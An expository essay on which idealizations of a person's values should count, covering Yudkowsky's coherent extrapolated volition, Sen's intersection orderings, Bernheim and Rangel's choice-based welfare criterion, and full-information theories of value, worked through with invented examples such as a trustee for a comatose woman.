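# Which idealizations of a person's values should count: drawing the boundary of the admissible set

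## What it means to idealize a person's values, and why a boundary is needed

To idealize a person's values is to work out what that person would want under better conditions, such as knowing the facts, having thought longer, or being calmer. The idea comes up whenever one party acts for another whose stated wishes look mistaken. Some moral philosophers also use it to explain what makes something valuable for someone. Ideal observer theory is closely related, but its judge is a neutral, fully informed spectator who is the same for everybody. Idealizing a person's values starts from that person and their own attachments, so the results may differ from one person to another.

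A person has many possible improved versions, which may want different things. One cautious proposal is to act for someone only in ways that every acceptable version of them would endorse. Under this proposal, accepting one more version can block an option that all the others favour, so the outcome depends heavily on which versions are included.

### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay on what goal a very powerful AI ought to have, begins with a man called Fred and two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred said but, intuitively, hasn't helped him.

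Yudkowsky describes the problem in several ways. Fred would be happier on opening B, and he would look back on choosing A with regret. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and named A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known where it was, he would have asked for B. All four descriptions favor B, so nobody has to choose between them. In other cases they can disagree. A man who grows fond of whatever he ends up with would look back contentedly on either box, so we couldn't use regret to decide between them, but we could still use what he would have asked for if he had known where the diamond was.

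Few people would object to giving Fred box B. The Fred who knows where the diamond is differs from the actual Fred by one belief, and we say "Fred wants box B" without noticing that we have imagined a different Fred.

Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, and the helper wants to know what code Fred would want an AI to run. To answer, Fred would need more than one new fact. He would need to learn whole disciplines, answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and gain new skills and perhaps a better brain. Even a successful crash course would take years, and he would reject many of his people's beliefs along the way. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognise the man he became. He also doubts that there is only one man Fred could become, since if Fred's history branched, the different Freds would probably write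 different programs. Still, the actual Fred's wishes are relevant. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips.

It is hard to say at what point between the boxes and the code the helper stopped speaking for Fred. If correcting his belief about the diamond served him, then teaching him some chemistry seems to as well, and so does giving him another year to think, easing a hatred he is ashamed of, or letting him talk things over with wiser friends. Each improvement resembles the one before it, but the result is less clearly Fred's each time.

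### The basic terms

An *idealization* is a full specification of how to improve a person's values, including what the person learns, how they reflect, in what order and for how long. A very short example is "Fred, but told where the diamond is". Applying an idealization to a person yields an *idealized ranking*, the improved person's order of preference among the available options. The *admissible set* contains the idealizations whose rankings count, and the *boundary* separates them from the rest. The *default* is what happens if nobody acts on the person's behalf.

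An idealization endorses an option when its ranking puts that option above the default, d. The *unanimity rule* permits acting on an option if and only if every idealization in the admissible set, A, endorses it.

Endorsement in this sense is weaker than agreement about what is best. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's proposal, describes hungry people whose preferences about pizza toppings do not cohere. Giving them pizza with a topping they currently like still helps them. Similarly, the idealizations of one hungry person may rank the toppings differently but all rank any of the pizzas above going without.

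### Idealized values as the source of value

Someone can treat idealizations as no more than a rough guide to what a person wants. On a more ambitious view, they are the foundation of value. Carlsmith calls this view idealizing subjectivism in *On the limits of idealized values*. It holds that something is intrinsically valuable relative to an agent if and only if, and because, the agent would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after some idealization procedure. Evaluative attitudes include desires, judgments, commitments and plans.

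The word "because" separates the view from moral realism, which holds that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitude to them. A realist could accept that a fully informed person would value exactly the good things, because their goodness is among the facts that person would know. The idealizing subjectivist reverses the explanation, holding that a thing is valuable relative to a person because the idealized person values it.

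Idealization is attractive partly because it allows people to be wrong about their own values without appealing to any standard outside themselves. Carlsmith offers eight cases, including these four. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot made by mischievous aliens. Denny is inclined to buy a grand piano although he knows that donating the $10,000 would save several lives, and he would choose differently if he pictured those lives more vividly. Cindy tries to raise average well-being but would switch to raising the total if she saw what her theory implies. Harriet takes sadistic pleasure in the thought of a colleague's failure and wishes she did not.

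Carlsmith remarks that only Alfred's case, of the eight, is straightforwardly a mistake about how to get what one already wants. Denny has his facts right. Harriet has two conflicting attitudes, and calling her mistaken means siding with one against the other. Much of the plausibility of idealizing comes from cases like Alfred's and Fred's box, but it is mostly intended for cases like Denny's and Harriet's.

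It would be easier to tell improvement from alteration if people had a fixed goal that we could identify and protect. Carlsmith imagines a robot with "maximize paperclips" written into a slot in its program. We could make that robot as clever and well informed as we liked, then check that the slot was unchanged. Human beliefs, habits and wants are too tangled for that. Idealization is supposed to turn them into coherent values, so those values do not exist beforehand for anyone to check against. A realist could at least favour the procedures most likely to find the moral truth, but a subjectivist has no such truth to appeal to. Even the subjectivist needs a boundary, because brainwashing and blows to the head also produce people with new values, and nobody wants to count their verdicts. Carlsmith himself doubts that any way of drawing the boundary has the authority its defenders hope for.

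### The clauses of coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal is more specific about the improvements. He wanted a future superintelligent AI to start from what humankind would wish under a list of changed conditions, and he briefly explained each one.

The first condition is that we "knew more", which the diamond example illustrates. But he saw a complication if Fred refuses to consider that box A might be empty, refuses to discuss what should happen if it is, and would still be indignant to find it empty. Correcting Fred's belief then no longer gives a clear answer, because his wishes on the point contradict each other.

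Yudkowsky illustrates "thought faster" with someone who plans to get a banana using an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would see and prefer a way that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. He then stretches the phrase, arbitrarily by his own account, beyond extra time to think, to include thinking smarter, with more computing power or more neurons.

The condition that we "were more the people we wished we were" brings in character. Fred has decided to murder Steve, and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people and needs to be stopping. In fact Fred hates Steve, and the explanation is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred, a hope that would deepen over the years. A less hateful Fred would repudiate the murder with horror. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred does not want to kill Steve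 in the relevant sense. That seems right, but the justification differs from the one for handing over box B. The helper sides with Fred's ideals over his hatred, and can do so with some confidence because Fred would too. The helper has much less guidance when a person has no settled view about which of their impulses they would rather lose. Arbital notes the same difficulty, since giving the idealized person more self-control raises the question of which parts of the self ought to control which others.

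Last, Yudkowsky asks what we would wish if we "had grown up farther together". He did not want to model the person someone would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell, since people develop among other people, and social life contributes to their niceness. Social life has other effects too, so he allows that the extrapolated volition may exclude some social influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. The extrapolation process therefore has to select the social influences that shape it.

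Arbital's restatement gives three core directions for idealizing an individual: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. It leaves out growing up together, so the two statements of the proposal describe different idealizations. Arbital also acknowledges that even "know more" seems complicated and value-laden.

Under the remaining clauses of Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, the system should act where the extrapolation converges and people's wishes cohere, and it should count only the desires that people would want it to count. A final clause lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself, which is why Yudkowsky calls the designers' starting version an "initial dynamic."

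### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky also proposed three measures, which he called ad hoc, of how far to trust an extrapolation. One is *spread*, or unpredictability. If the best available prediction is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your extrapolated volition is spread. Another is *muddle*, or self-contradiction, as when you would complain if you didn't get the banana but wouldn't want it if you did.

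*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, with their actual decision as the zero point. At short distance, they would readily agree once it was explained. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Box B is close to Fred, and sparing Steve is at medium distance. But Yudkowsky suspects that we would think of the Steve case as close too if people routinely modified their own minds. If he is right, distance depends partly on which changes a culture is used to, so a boundary based on distance would change with the culture.

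Yudkowsky recommended that one human helping another extrapolate the other's wishes only a short distance. If the other person has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that, because people extrapolate each other badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. He thought a superintelligent system called for different precautions, one of which was to require weaker grounds for preventing something than for bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist.

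The unanimity rule takes that asymmetry to its limit, since a single dissent blocks action. Yudkowsky's definition of coherence is less strict. It depends on how strong and clear wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a slight, muddled preference of 60%. Later in the same essay he moved these rules out of the core of the proposal, partly because he worried that demanding unrealistic unanimity would prevent any improvement on the designers' first attempt.

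Yudkowsky also denied, in the comments on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), claiming that all humans end up with the same moral outlook under any particular method of extrapolation. He later explained that "coherent" describes how the system should behave, which is to act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition and, where several endpoints are possible, to keep acceptable routes open without choosing among them. He mostly had in mind combining many people's wishes, but he allowed that one could extrapolate a single person into a range of outcomes and look for coherence within that range.

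A boundary is needed even when spread is low. Spread measures how unsure we are about where one procedure leads. Two procedures can each have a perfectly predictable result and still disagree, and that disagreement comes from the choice of procedure.

### What unanimity offers and what it leaves open

The unanimity rule is attractive because nobody has to identify the one correct idealization, decide how much weight a studious Fred should have against a sociable one, or compare how strongly the two of them feel. If the correct idealization is anywhere in the admissible set, it endorses any action the helper takes. But the rule offers no protection when the helper leaves a bad default in place, which the person might also regret.

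But the rule contains the phrase "for every idealization in A", so it cannot permit or forbid anything until someone specifies what is in A. If A is empty, every option passes, because there is no one to object. If A contains every process that can turn one mind into another, including brainwashing, then hardly anything passes, because for almost any option some process could produce a Fred who hates it. Sensible boundaries lie between these extremes, but requiring agreement does not by itself give a reason to prefer one of them over another.

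Idealizations can differ in three respects. One is the *informational condition*, which covers what facts and experiences the person has and how vividly. Denny already knows the figures, but grasping them more vividly would still change his mind.

Another is the manner of reflection, meaning the person's abilities and character, the time they have, and their *reflection environment* (the setting, helpers and tools with which they think). Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help is to work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences run in a circle. Their answer might vary wildly with how one explained the problem, and in that case Arbital suggests falling back on something simpler, such as whatever they would pick from all three at once. The explanations could all be accurate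 and still lead the person to understand the same fact in different ways.

The remaining respect is *reflection order*, the sequence in which the person meets arguments, facts and experiences. None of the four improvements in the 2004 list determines it. A case in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* shows how it could matter, although Yudkowsky uses the case for another purpose. Bob opposes abortion, and he settled on his idea of what a person is while confused about the nature of consciousness. Yudkowsky holds that a fully informed Bob would not have been tempted by that idea. Two Bobs could receive the same science and arguments, one before he has formed any view of personhood and the other after living by his idea for twenty years. The late lesson might undo everything that the early one would have prevented. If it does not, the two Bobs end up with different values despite starting alike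 and considering the same material, which is *path dependence*.

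## How the choice of boundary changes which options are unanimously endorsed

Someone who acts for Bob and accepts both the early-taught Bob and the late-taught Bob as idealizations of him has to look for options that both endorse. "They would all endorse it" can mean something stronger or weaker than the unanimity rule requires, and what happens when the admissible set grows depends partly on which meaning is used.

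### Three readings of "endorsed by all"

On the strongest reading of unanimous endorsement, an option must be best in every admissible ranking. The unanimity rule requires only that the option be better than the default in every ranking. On the weakest reading, the option must be *unbeaten*, meaning that no single rival ranks above it in every ranking. An option can be unbeaten even if every idealization prefers some alternative to it, as long as there is no one alternative that they all prefer.

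Let S be an admissible set of rankings, and let T be a larger set that contains S. If every ranking in T puts option x above the default, then every ranking in S does too, because S is part of T. Moving from S to T can therefore remove options from those unanimously endorsed, but never add any. The same argument works if an option must be best in every ranking, rather than just above the default.

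For unbeaten options the argument runs the other way. If x is unbeaten in S, then for each rival y at least one ranking in S does not put y above x. That ranking is still there in T, so y does not beat x in T either. Enlarging the set can add unbeaten options but never remove one. In symbols, if S ⊆ T, then

- Best(T) ⊆ Best(S)
- Better(T) ⊆ Better(S)
- Unbeaten(S) ⊆ Unbeaten(T)

The proof uses no facts about idealizations, so it would hold equally for a jury. It doesn't show how often adding a ranking changes which options are unanimously endorsed, because that depends on what the ranking contains.

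### Six idealizations of one person

Suppose Nora is in a coma and a trustee looks after her savings. By default the money stays in the bank. Option A pays for her nephew's schooling, option B restores the family house, and option C gives the money to famine relief abroad. (Here A is an option, not the admissible set.) Argument P is that distance does not weaken a duty to help, and argument Q is that one's own family comes first. The invented scores below show how far each idealized Nora ranks each option above or below the default, which scores 0 in every row.

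| Idealization | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts corrected | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| 2. Facts corrected, plus a year's reflection | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 3. Argument P before argument Q | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4. Argument Q before argument P | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| 5. Vivid acquaintance with all the lives affected | 1 | −1 | 8 |
| 6. Present attachments removed | −1 | −2 | 5 |

Rows 3 and 4 contain the same two arguments in opposite order. Why order should matter is a separate question. The next table shows how the three lists change as the trustee admits more rows.

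| Rows admitted | Best in every row | Better than the default in every row | Unbeaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | B | A, B, C | B |
| 2–3 | none | A, B, C | B, C |
| 1–3 | none | A, B | A, B, C |
| 1–4 | none | A, B | A, B, C |
| 1–5 | none | A | A, B, C |
| 1–6 | none | none | A, B, C, default |

With row 2 alone, restoring the house is best. In row 3, famine relief is best, so no option is best in both rows, and by the monotonicity result the trustee cannot change that by adding more rows. For most real sets of idealizations, this reading would probably permit nothing.

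Under the unanimity rule, admitting row 1 removes famine relief from the endorsed options. Row 1 is the most modest idealization in the table, since it only corrects Nora's factual beliefs. A boundary that admits only cautious idealizations can therefore still block an option that more ambitious ones favour. Admitting row 4 changes nothing, because famine relief is already gone. If the trustee had admitted row 4 before row 1, row 4 would have removed famine relief and row 1 would have made no difference. After row 4, row 5 removes the house and row 6 removes the schooling.

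Meanwhile, the list of unbeaten options grows as rows are added. The house outranks the schooling in rows 2 and 3, so the schooling is beaten when only those rows count. Row 1 ranks the schooling first, so the schooling stays unbeaten once that row is added. The default joins the list only when row 6 is added, because the schooling outranks it in all the rows added before. The default is unbeaten exactly when no option ranks above it in every row, and the unanimity rule then permits nothing.

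Two trustees could start from the same six rows and disagree about the boundary. One leaves out row 6 because she thinks Nora without her attachments is no longer Nora. Of the three options, only the schooling then passes. The other leaves out row 1 as too shallow and row 4 because hearing Q first prejudices Nora against P, and then only famine relief passes. Both trustees follow the unanimity rule, but they send the money to different places. If row 6 is a borderline case, it is also unclear whether the first trustee may act.

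### Sen's intersection orderings

Welfare economists have long used the idea of keeping only the comparisons on which several rankings agree. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, applied it to whether one person's gain can outweigh another's loss. Economists had mostly assumed that welfare is either fully comparable between people or not comparable at all. Sen pointed out that people often make judgments that need only partial comparability, and he developed a continuum of assumptions between the two extremes.

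In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) gave the example of Nero and the burning of Rome. We can accept that Nero gained less from the fire than the other Romans together lost, without knowing exactly how his feelings compare with theirs. Suppose Nero gains 10 units on his own scale, and each of 1,000 other Romans loses 5 on theirs. The fire is then an overall improvement only if one of Nero's units is worth more than 500 of another Roman's, which is implausible.

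Sen ranks the outcomes under every exchange rate that seems reasonable and keeps only the comparisons on which all the rankings agree. The result is an *intersection ordering*, which may leave some pairs unranked. Suppose a banquet gives Nero 10 units and takes 8 from a servant. It is an improvement if their units count equally and a loss if Nero's count half as much as the servant's. If both rates are admissible, the method doesn't rank the outcomes with and without the banquet. It ranks every pair if only one rate is admissible, but if every positive rate is, it can rank two outcomes only when nobody's interests conflict over them.

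This continuum is useful for Nora because the unanimity rule uses only the sign of each score. Famine relief fails because it scores −1 in row 1, whatever its other scores. Suppose instead that scores in different rows are roughly comparable, and that no row deserves more than *k* times the weight of another. An option then beats the default under every admissible weighting if its positive scores total more than *k* times the size of its negative total. Famine relief's positive scores total 23 and its negative scores total −4, so it passes when *k* is below 5.75. The house passes below 4 and the schooling below 13. When *k* is 1, there is only one weighting, and famine relief has the highest total at 19, followed by the schooling at 12 and the house at 9. As *k* grows without limit, the test approaches the unanimity rule, and no option passes.

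Sen thought that fairly limited comparability is often enough for a definite decision. It is enough here because all three options beat the default at any *k* below 4. But the trustee now has to defend the claim that a studious Nora's 4 and a vividly informed Nora's 8 are on roughly the same scale, and also has to choose *k*, which is another boundary.

Requiring agreement does very little by itself to limit the possible verdicts. A *quasi-ordering* is a ranking that may leave pairs unranked but whose comparisons chain: if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z. *Intersection Quasi-Orderings* (Bossert 1999) gives a short proof of Donaldson and Weymark's theorem that every quasi-ordering is the intersection of some collection of complete orderings. So for any pattern of partial verdicts that chains in this way, there is a set of complete rankings that have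 exactly those verdicts in common. For example, two rankings are enough to produce the verdict "A is better than the default" and no verdict on any other pair. From best to worst, one runs A, default, B, C and the other runs C, B, A, default. Ruling out an arbitrary pattern therefore depends on whether the person really has idealizations with the required rankings, and whether those idealizations belong in the set.

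A missing verdict also doesn't mean that two options are tied. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, uses intersections to analyse what "better" means in general. Following the philosopher Joshua Gert, he takes x to be better than y if and only if rationality requires preferring x to y, which means that every rationally permissible preference ordering ranks x above y. Two things are equally good if rationality requires indifference between them. If it permits preferring either one, they are *on a par*. He takes this term from Ruth Chang, whose example is Mozart and Michelangelo as artists. She argues that they are not equally good, because if they were, a slightly better Mozart would have to be better than Michelangelo, and he does not seem to be.

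Nora's rows 2 and 3 have the same feature. If the house gained half a point in both rows, famine relief would still rank above it in row 3. So the trustee cannot treat Nora as indifferent between the house and famine relief. Rabinowicz also needs a boundary, in his case around the permissible orderings. He assumes that the person is familiar with what she is comparing, but admits that it is hard to say how familiar she must be, because complete knowledge may be impossible and requiring her to know which thing is better would make the definition circular.

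### How vetoes accumulate

Suppose each idealization has a 5% chance of ranking a given option at or below the default, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* idealizations rank it above the default is then 0.95ⁿ, which is about 36% for 20 idealizations and about 0.6% for 100. This probability halves with roughly every 14 idealizations added. In a large enough set, at least one idealization will therefore almost certainly reject the option, even though each is very likely to accept it.

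Independence is a poor assumption, though, because the idealizations all start from the same person and many share most of their content. If the 20 fall into four groups of five, and the members of each group always agree, there are only four chances of a veto and the option survives with probability 81%. If all 20 always agree, the probability is 95%.

Verdicts may also be correlated because some options are more controversial than others. Suppose half of all options are easy to accept, as feeding a hungry person presumably is, and each idealization has a 1% chance of rejecting them. The other half are contentious, with a 9% chance of rejection. The average is still 5%, but an option drawn at random now has about an 18% chance of surviving 100 idealizations. A boundary this wide filters out nearly all the contentious options but keeps about 37% of the easy ones.

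Correlation can also leave fewer options unanimously endorsed. If 20 idealizations each reject 5% of options but never the same ones, no option survives. Something like this could happen if the trustee picks idealizations for their variety, each with its own peculiar objection. The number of idealizations is therefore a poor guide to how restrictive a set is, since a single eccentric Nora may veto every option, and a hundred near-copies of the studious Nora veto little more than one of them does.

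A helper can also offset vetoes by thinking of more options. With 20 independent idealizations, one option has a 36% chance of avoiding a veto, but if ten options each have that chance independently, the probability that at least one survives is about 99%. The trustee might split the savings between the nephew and the famine, or pay for schooling in a way that even the Nora of row 6 would accept. This calculation somewhat overstates the trustee's chances, because an idealization that rejects one use of the money may also reject similar uses.

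### Unanimity among a person's actual choices

The trustee has to imagine all six of her rankings. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel 2008), a working paper whose journal version appeared in 2009, builds a similar criterion out of what people choose. It addresses the problem that the same person chooses differently depending on things that seem to have no bearing on her welfare, such as how a seller presents the options or a number she has just heard. Bernheim and Rangel call these *ancillary conditions*. A menu together with an ancillary condition is a choice situation. They propose that x is better than y for a person if, across all the choice situations relevant to her welfare, she never chooses y when x is available.

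Bernheim and Rangel prove that their welfare criterion is equivalent to unanimity under two conditions: each ancillary condition brings out a consistent set of preferences, like a separate self, and every menu can occur under every ancillary condition. Then x is better than y on their criterion if and only if every self ranks x above y. The definition refers only to choices, so it doesn't require that such selves exist in the brain. They also show that if a person picks an option from a menu in a situation that counts, the criterion never ranks anything else on that menu above it. Among all criteria with this property, theirs ranks the most pairs.

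One of their examples matches Arbital's pizza eater, who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Suppose she picks onions when all three are on offer. She then never picks pineapple when she could have onions, and never picks mushrooms when she could have pineapple. Onions and mushrooms stay unranked, because she takes mushrooms from the pair but onions from the full menu. This breaks the circle and leaves onions as the only topping on the full menu that nothing improves on, which supports Arbital's suggestion of falling back on what she would choose from all three. But an economist can leave out too much evidence. Discarding the three-way choice and keeping only the pairs brings the circle back, so that every topping has another that improves on it.

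#### Deciding which choices count

Bernheim and Rangel call the removal of choice situations *pruning* and note that it lets their relation rank more pairs, which is the monotonicity result again. They also warn about ties. Suppose y beats x if it is at least as good in every admissible ranking and strictly better in at least one. If x and y tie in the only admissible ranking, both are unbeaten, but adding a ranking that places y above x removes x from the unbeaten list. Adding rankings is guaranteed never to remove an option from that list only if beating means being strictly better in every ranking.

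Bernheim and Rangel use an example to show why it is hard to decide which choices to discard. A person chooses y over x the day before, but x over y when the moment comes. Some would discard the later choice as a lapse of self-control. Others would discard the earlier one because the person cannot properly appreciate the reward from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone cannot settle this, and would keep both and accept the ambiguity unless someone gives a good reason to drop one.

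Bernheim and Rangel think the most acceptable reason to discard a choice is that the person misunderstood her options. She may have overlooked some of them, forgotten a relevant fact, or wrongly predicted the consequences. For example, American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that they want to be hit, so Bernheim and Rangel would discard those choices and rely on the ones the visitors make when they are paying attention to the traffic. Evidence of the mistake can come from outside the choices themselves, including from neuroscience. If someone chose differently when part of the information was in writing, the fact that the room was dark is relevant because she may not have been able to read it.

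This narrow boundary gives Fred box B, because he was wrong about what was in the boxes. It doesn't change Harriet's pleasure in her colleague's failure, because she fully understands her options.

They are more doubtful about the other tests. One test keeps only the choices that fit together, but any choice fits with itself, so the result depends on how wide a set of choices is checked. Another follows what the person does most often, but there is no neutral way to count situations, because anyone can inflate the count with trivial variants. She may also see most clearly in a situation that is rare.

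Letting the person decide which of her choices should count does not by itself resolve conflicts between them. Bernheim and Rangel argue that a choice between choices is only one more choice situation. Adding it to the evidence can create new conflicts but cannot remove old ones. It helps only if we also discard the choice that lost, which gives the later choice an authority that the evidence does not justify. Asking her to choose again at a higher level raises the same problem, and choices at different levels may conflict. The argument also applies to idealizations. If we ask a reflective Nora which Noras should count, we add her opinion to theirs, and someone still has to decide whether hers outranks theirs.

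#### The complaint that the criterion says too little

The usual criticism is that a relation that respects every relevant choice will leave too many pairs unranked. Michael Mandler warned in 2006 of "policy paralysis" when preferences are incomplete, because the set of outcomes that nothing clearly improves on can be very large. Bouacida and Martin describe a continuing debate, involving Rubinstein and Salant as well as Manzini and Mariotti, over how detailed a model of the chooser is needed to get precise guidance from inconsistent choices. The case for a model is that it can separate mistakes from preferences. Without one, a single careless choice of y can leave x and y unranked, however often the person has chosen x.

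Bernheim and Rangel concede that the relation may be extremely coarse when conflicts are severe, and that choice might become useless as a guide if one considered every conceivable situation. They reply that real behaviour is mostly more orderly than that. They prove that as a person's choices approach those of a consistent chooser, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion approaches the standard one, so small inconsistencies produce only small gaps between the two. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a later paper on the approach, makes the same defence.

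The reply rests on a factual claim about how consistent people are. Bouacida and Martin (2021), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, tested this claim on standard laboratory and field data sets by measuring how precisely the criterion identifies what a person should have from each menu. They also tested a rival, the transitive core, which Nishimura (2018) proposed in *The transitive core* to infer a person's true preferences when mistakes have made her choices cyclical. Both approaches left little ambiguity for most individuals. How well they performed was closely related to how often a person directly reversed her choice between two options, and to how many of her inconsistencies were reversals of this kind.

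So the complaint seems overstated for the kinds of choices economists usually study. How far this reassures Nora's trustee depends on where the boundary is drawn. Idealizations that differ by a few corrected facts may well agree about as often as one shopper's choices on different days. There is much less reason to expect that level of agreement between an idealization that keeps Nora's attachments and one that removes them.

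### "Do this", "don't", and the privilege of the default

One way to loosen the unanimity rule is to require more agreement for some purposes than for others. Yudkowsky, for example, required more for "do this" than for "don't". The narrower a range of futures is, he proposed, the more agreement the system should need to steer people into it, and the less it should need to keep them out. This makes sense because steering people into a narrow range closes off almost every other future, whereas keeping them out closes off only that range.

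The unanimity rule also calls for caution about the helper's own projects, but it sets the highest possible bar for preventing what other people are about to do, where Yudkowsky sets a low one. In his example, the system has to act to protect the cheesecakes. If they will otherwise be destroyed, their destruction is the default, and the unanimity rule permits a rescue only if every idealization endorses it.

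Any rule that requires unanimity gives the default a large advantage, because a single idealization that does not prefer the alternative is enough to block it. With all six idealizations in the table admitted, Nora's money stays in the bank even though five of them would rather pay for the schooling.

The result also depends heavily on the default. Suppose that if the trustee does nothing, a court will replace her with someone who restores the house, which makes the house the default. No option ranks above it in all six rows, so the house gets the money, although in rows 5 and 6 Nora would rather have left the money in the bank. In general, an option stays in place as the default exactly when it is unbeaten. With all six rows, every option is unbeaten, so the unanimity rule preserves whichever option is the default.

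The helper may have predicted the rankings badly, and intervening can do harm that is hard to undo. These are good reasons to give the default some advantage when it leaves the person free to choose later, as it does if Nora may wake up and find her savings intact. They are much weaker when the default is itself irreversible.

A less demanding threshold would reduce the advantage. If five out of six idealizations were enough, the schooling would pass despite the one objection. But the trustee would then have to count idealizations, and it isn't clear how, because the result would depend on how finely she divides up the possibilities. Suppose she splits row 6 into a Nora who loses her attachments suddenly and one who loses them gradually, and both rate the schooling at −1. The schooling now has five supporters out of seven and fails. Under unanimity the split makes no difference, because one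 objection is already enough to block the schooling.

The default also has an advantage in decisions about the procedure itself. Yudkowsky remarked that compromise is almost impossible to get rid of if people have to compromise on how to get rid of it. Unanimity has a worse version of the same problem. If the existing admissible set is the default, a proposal to exclude row 6 needs the endorsement of the Nora in row 6. She might agree, but if she doesn't, a boundary that was too wide at the start will stay too wide.

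## What the idealized person knows

Two of the six idealizations of Nora differ mainly in what she knows. In row 1, only her factual mistakes are corrected, while in row 5 she has vivid knowledge of every life the money could affect. These two versions of Nora disagree about famine relief, although the trustee could reasonably call either one well informed.

Philosophers differ on what the idealized person must know. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a forum post by crazy88 and Luke Muehlhauser on how Yudkowsky's proposal relates to older moral philosophy, collects several definitions. John Rawls (1971) wanted the person to review the relevant facts and imagine what carrying out each plan would be like. John Harsanyi (1982) asked for all the relevant factual information, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind, but did not mention imagining anything. An accurate table of outcomes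 might therefore be enough for Harsanyi but not for Rawls. Both also speak of "relevant" facts, so someone has to decide which facts are relevant.

### Exposure, advice and imagination

Richard Brandt (1979) tests desires with a procedure he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the procedure uses the accepted science of the person's own day, whatever else the public evidence supports, and logic. The person brings this information to mind repeatedly and as vividly as possible. Some desires fade as a result, and new ones may appear. Brandt calls the desires that survive or emerge rational, and proposes to use "good" for what a person would rationally desire.

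In one of Brandt's examples, a Harvard professor is weighing an offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy. If only Harvard's prestige holds him back, the test is whether he would still care about prestige after thinking repeatedly about what it has actually done for him. Repetition matters because knowing a fact may not be enough to change a desire. A man who has feared dogs since one bit him at the age of four may still cross the road to avoid them, even though he knows that most are harmless.

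Brandt's procedure doesn't specify how often or how vividly the person must think about a fact. It also limits the person to the science of their day, and Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objects that this makes their good implausibly relative to that day. A patient in 1800 who wanted his doctor to bleed him might have kept that desire after reviewing all the medical knowledge of his time, but bleeding would still have harmed him. The limit makes more sense for a trustee, who cannot use facts that nobody has, than for a helper whose knowledge goes beyond current science. Arbital's version of coherent extrapolated volition drops the limit and gives the idealized people everything the AI knows.

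Peter Railton treats the fully informed person as an adviser to the actual one, because their needs may differ. Someone who wants to see a film would do well to look up the session times, but as crazy88 and Muehlhauser point out, a fully informed version of her already knows them and has no wish to look them up. On Railton's account, a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid information about herself and her circumstances and made no errors of reasoning.

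In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, who feels ill in a foreign country and wants milk. The informed Lonnie knows that clear liquids would help and milk would not, so he wants the ill Lonnie to want clear liquids. Railton thinks people can also discover such things by trial and error. Lonnie might happen to drink clear liquids, feel better, and after a few episodes begin to want them when he is ill.

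Lonnie's case is fairly easy because he already wants to be well. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, describes a harder one. David, who is miserable abroad, thinks of turning on the radio, although it has only boring news, and does not know about a music festival near his apartment. If David is already a music fan, we can predict that his adviser would send him to the festival, but then the advice rests on his present desires. If he would become a fan only with full information, Zhuang doubts that going would be good for the actual David, who may feel nothing for music.

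That doubt seems too strong if David would enjoy the music once he heard it. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if they tried it, and who could presumably benefit from eating some. Zhuang's objection is stronger if David would need years of training to enjoy the festival. A helper who wants to inform David must therefore decide whether the informed David acquires new tastes or only learns which tastes he could acquire.

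In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1989) defined a value, roughly, as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, which he took to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it. Harriet might imagine her colleague's failure in every detail and enjoy it as much as ever, but the failure would still not be a value for her if she did not want to want it. Sobel describes an everyday practice that supports Lewis. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and they assume that this improves their judgment.

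But "fullest possible" could mean possible for this person, for any human being, or for some larger mind. Someone deaf from birth can only partly imagine hearing a concert. If the limit is what she can imagine, she and a hearing person will face the same choice with different information.

Denny's choice between the piano and the donation shows how the three conditions could give different answers. Under Brandt's procedure, repeated thought about the lives he could save might gradually end his wish for the piano, or the repetition might numb him to those lives. Railton's adviser might be moved by the lives and still want the actual Denny to have the piano, knowing how he would feel without it. On Lewis's account, Denny might still want the piano after imagining everything but no longer want to want it.

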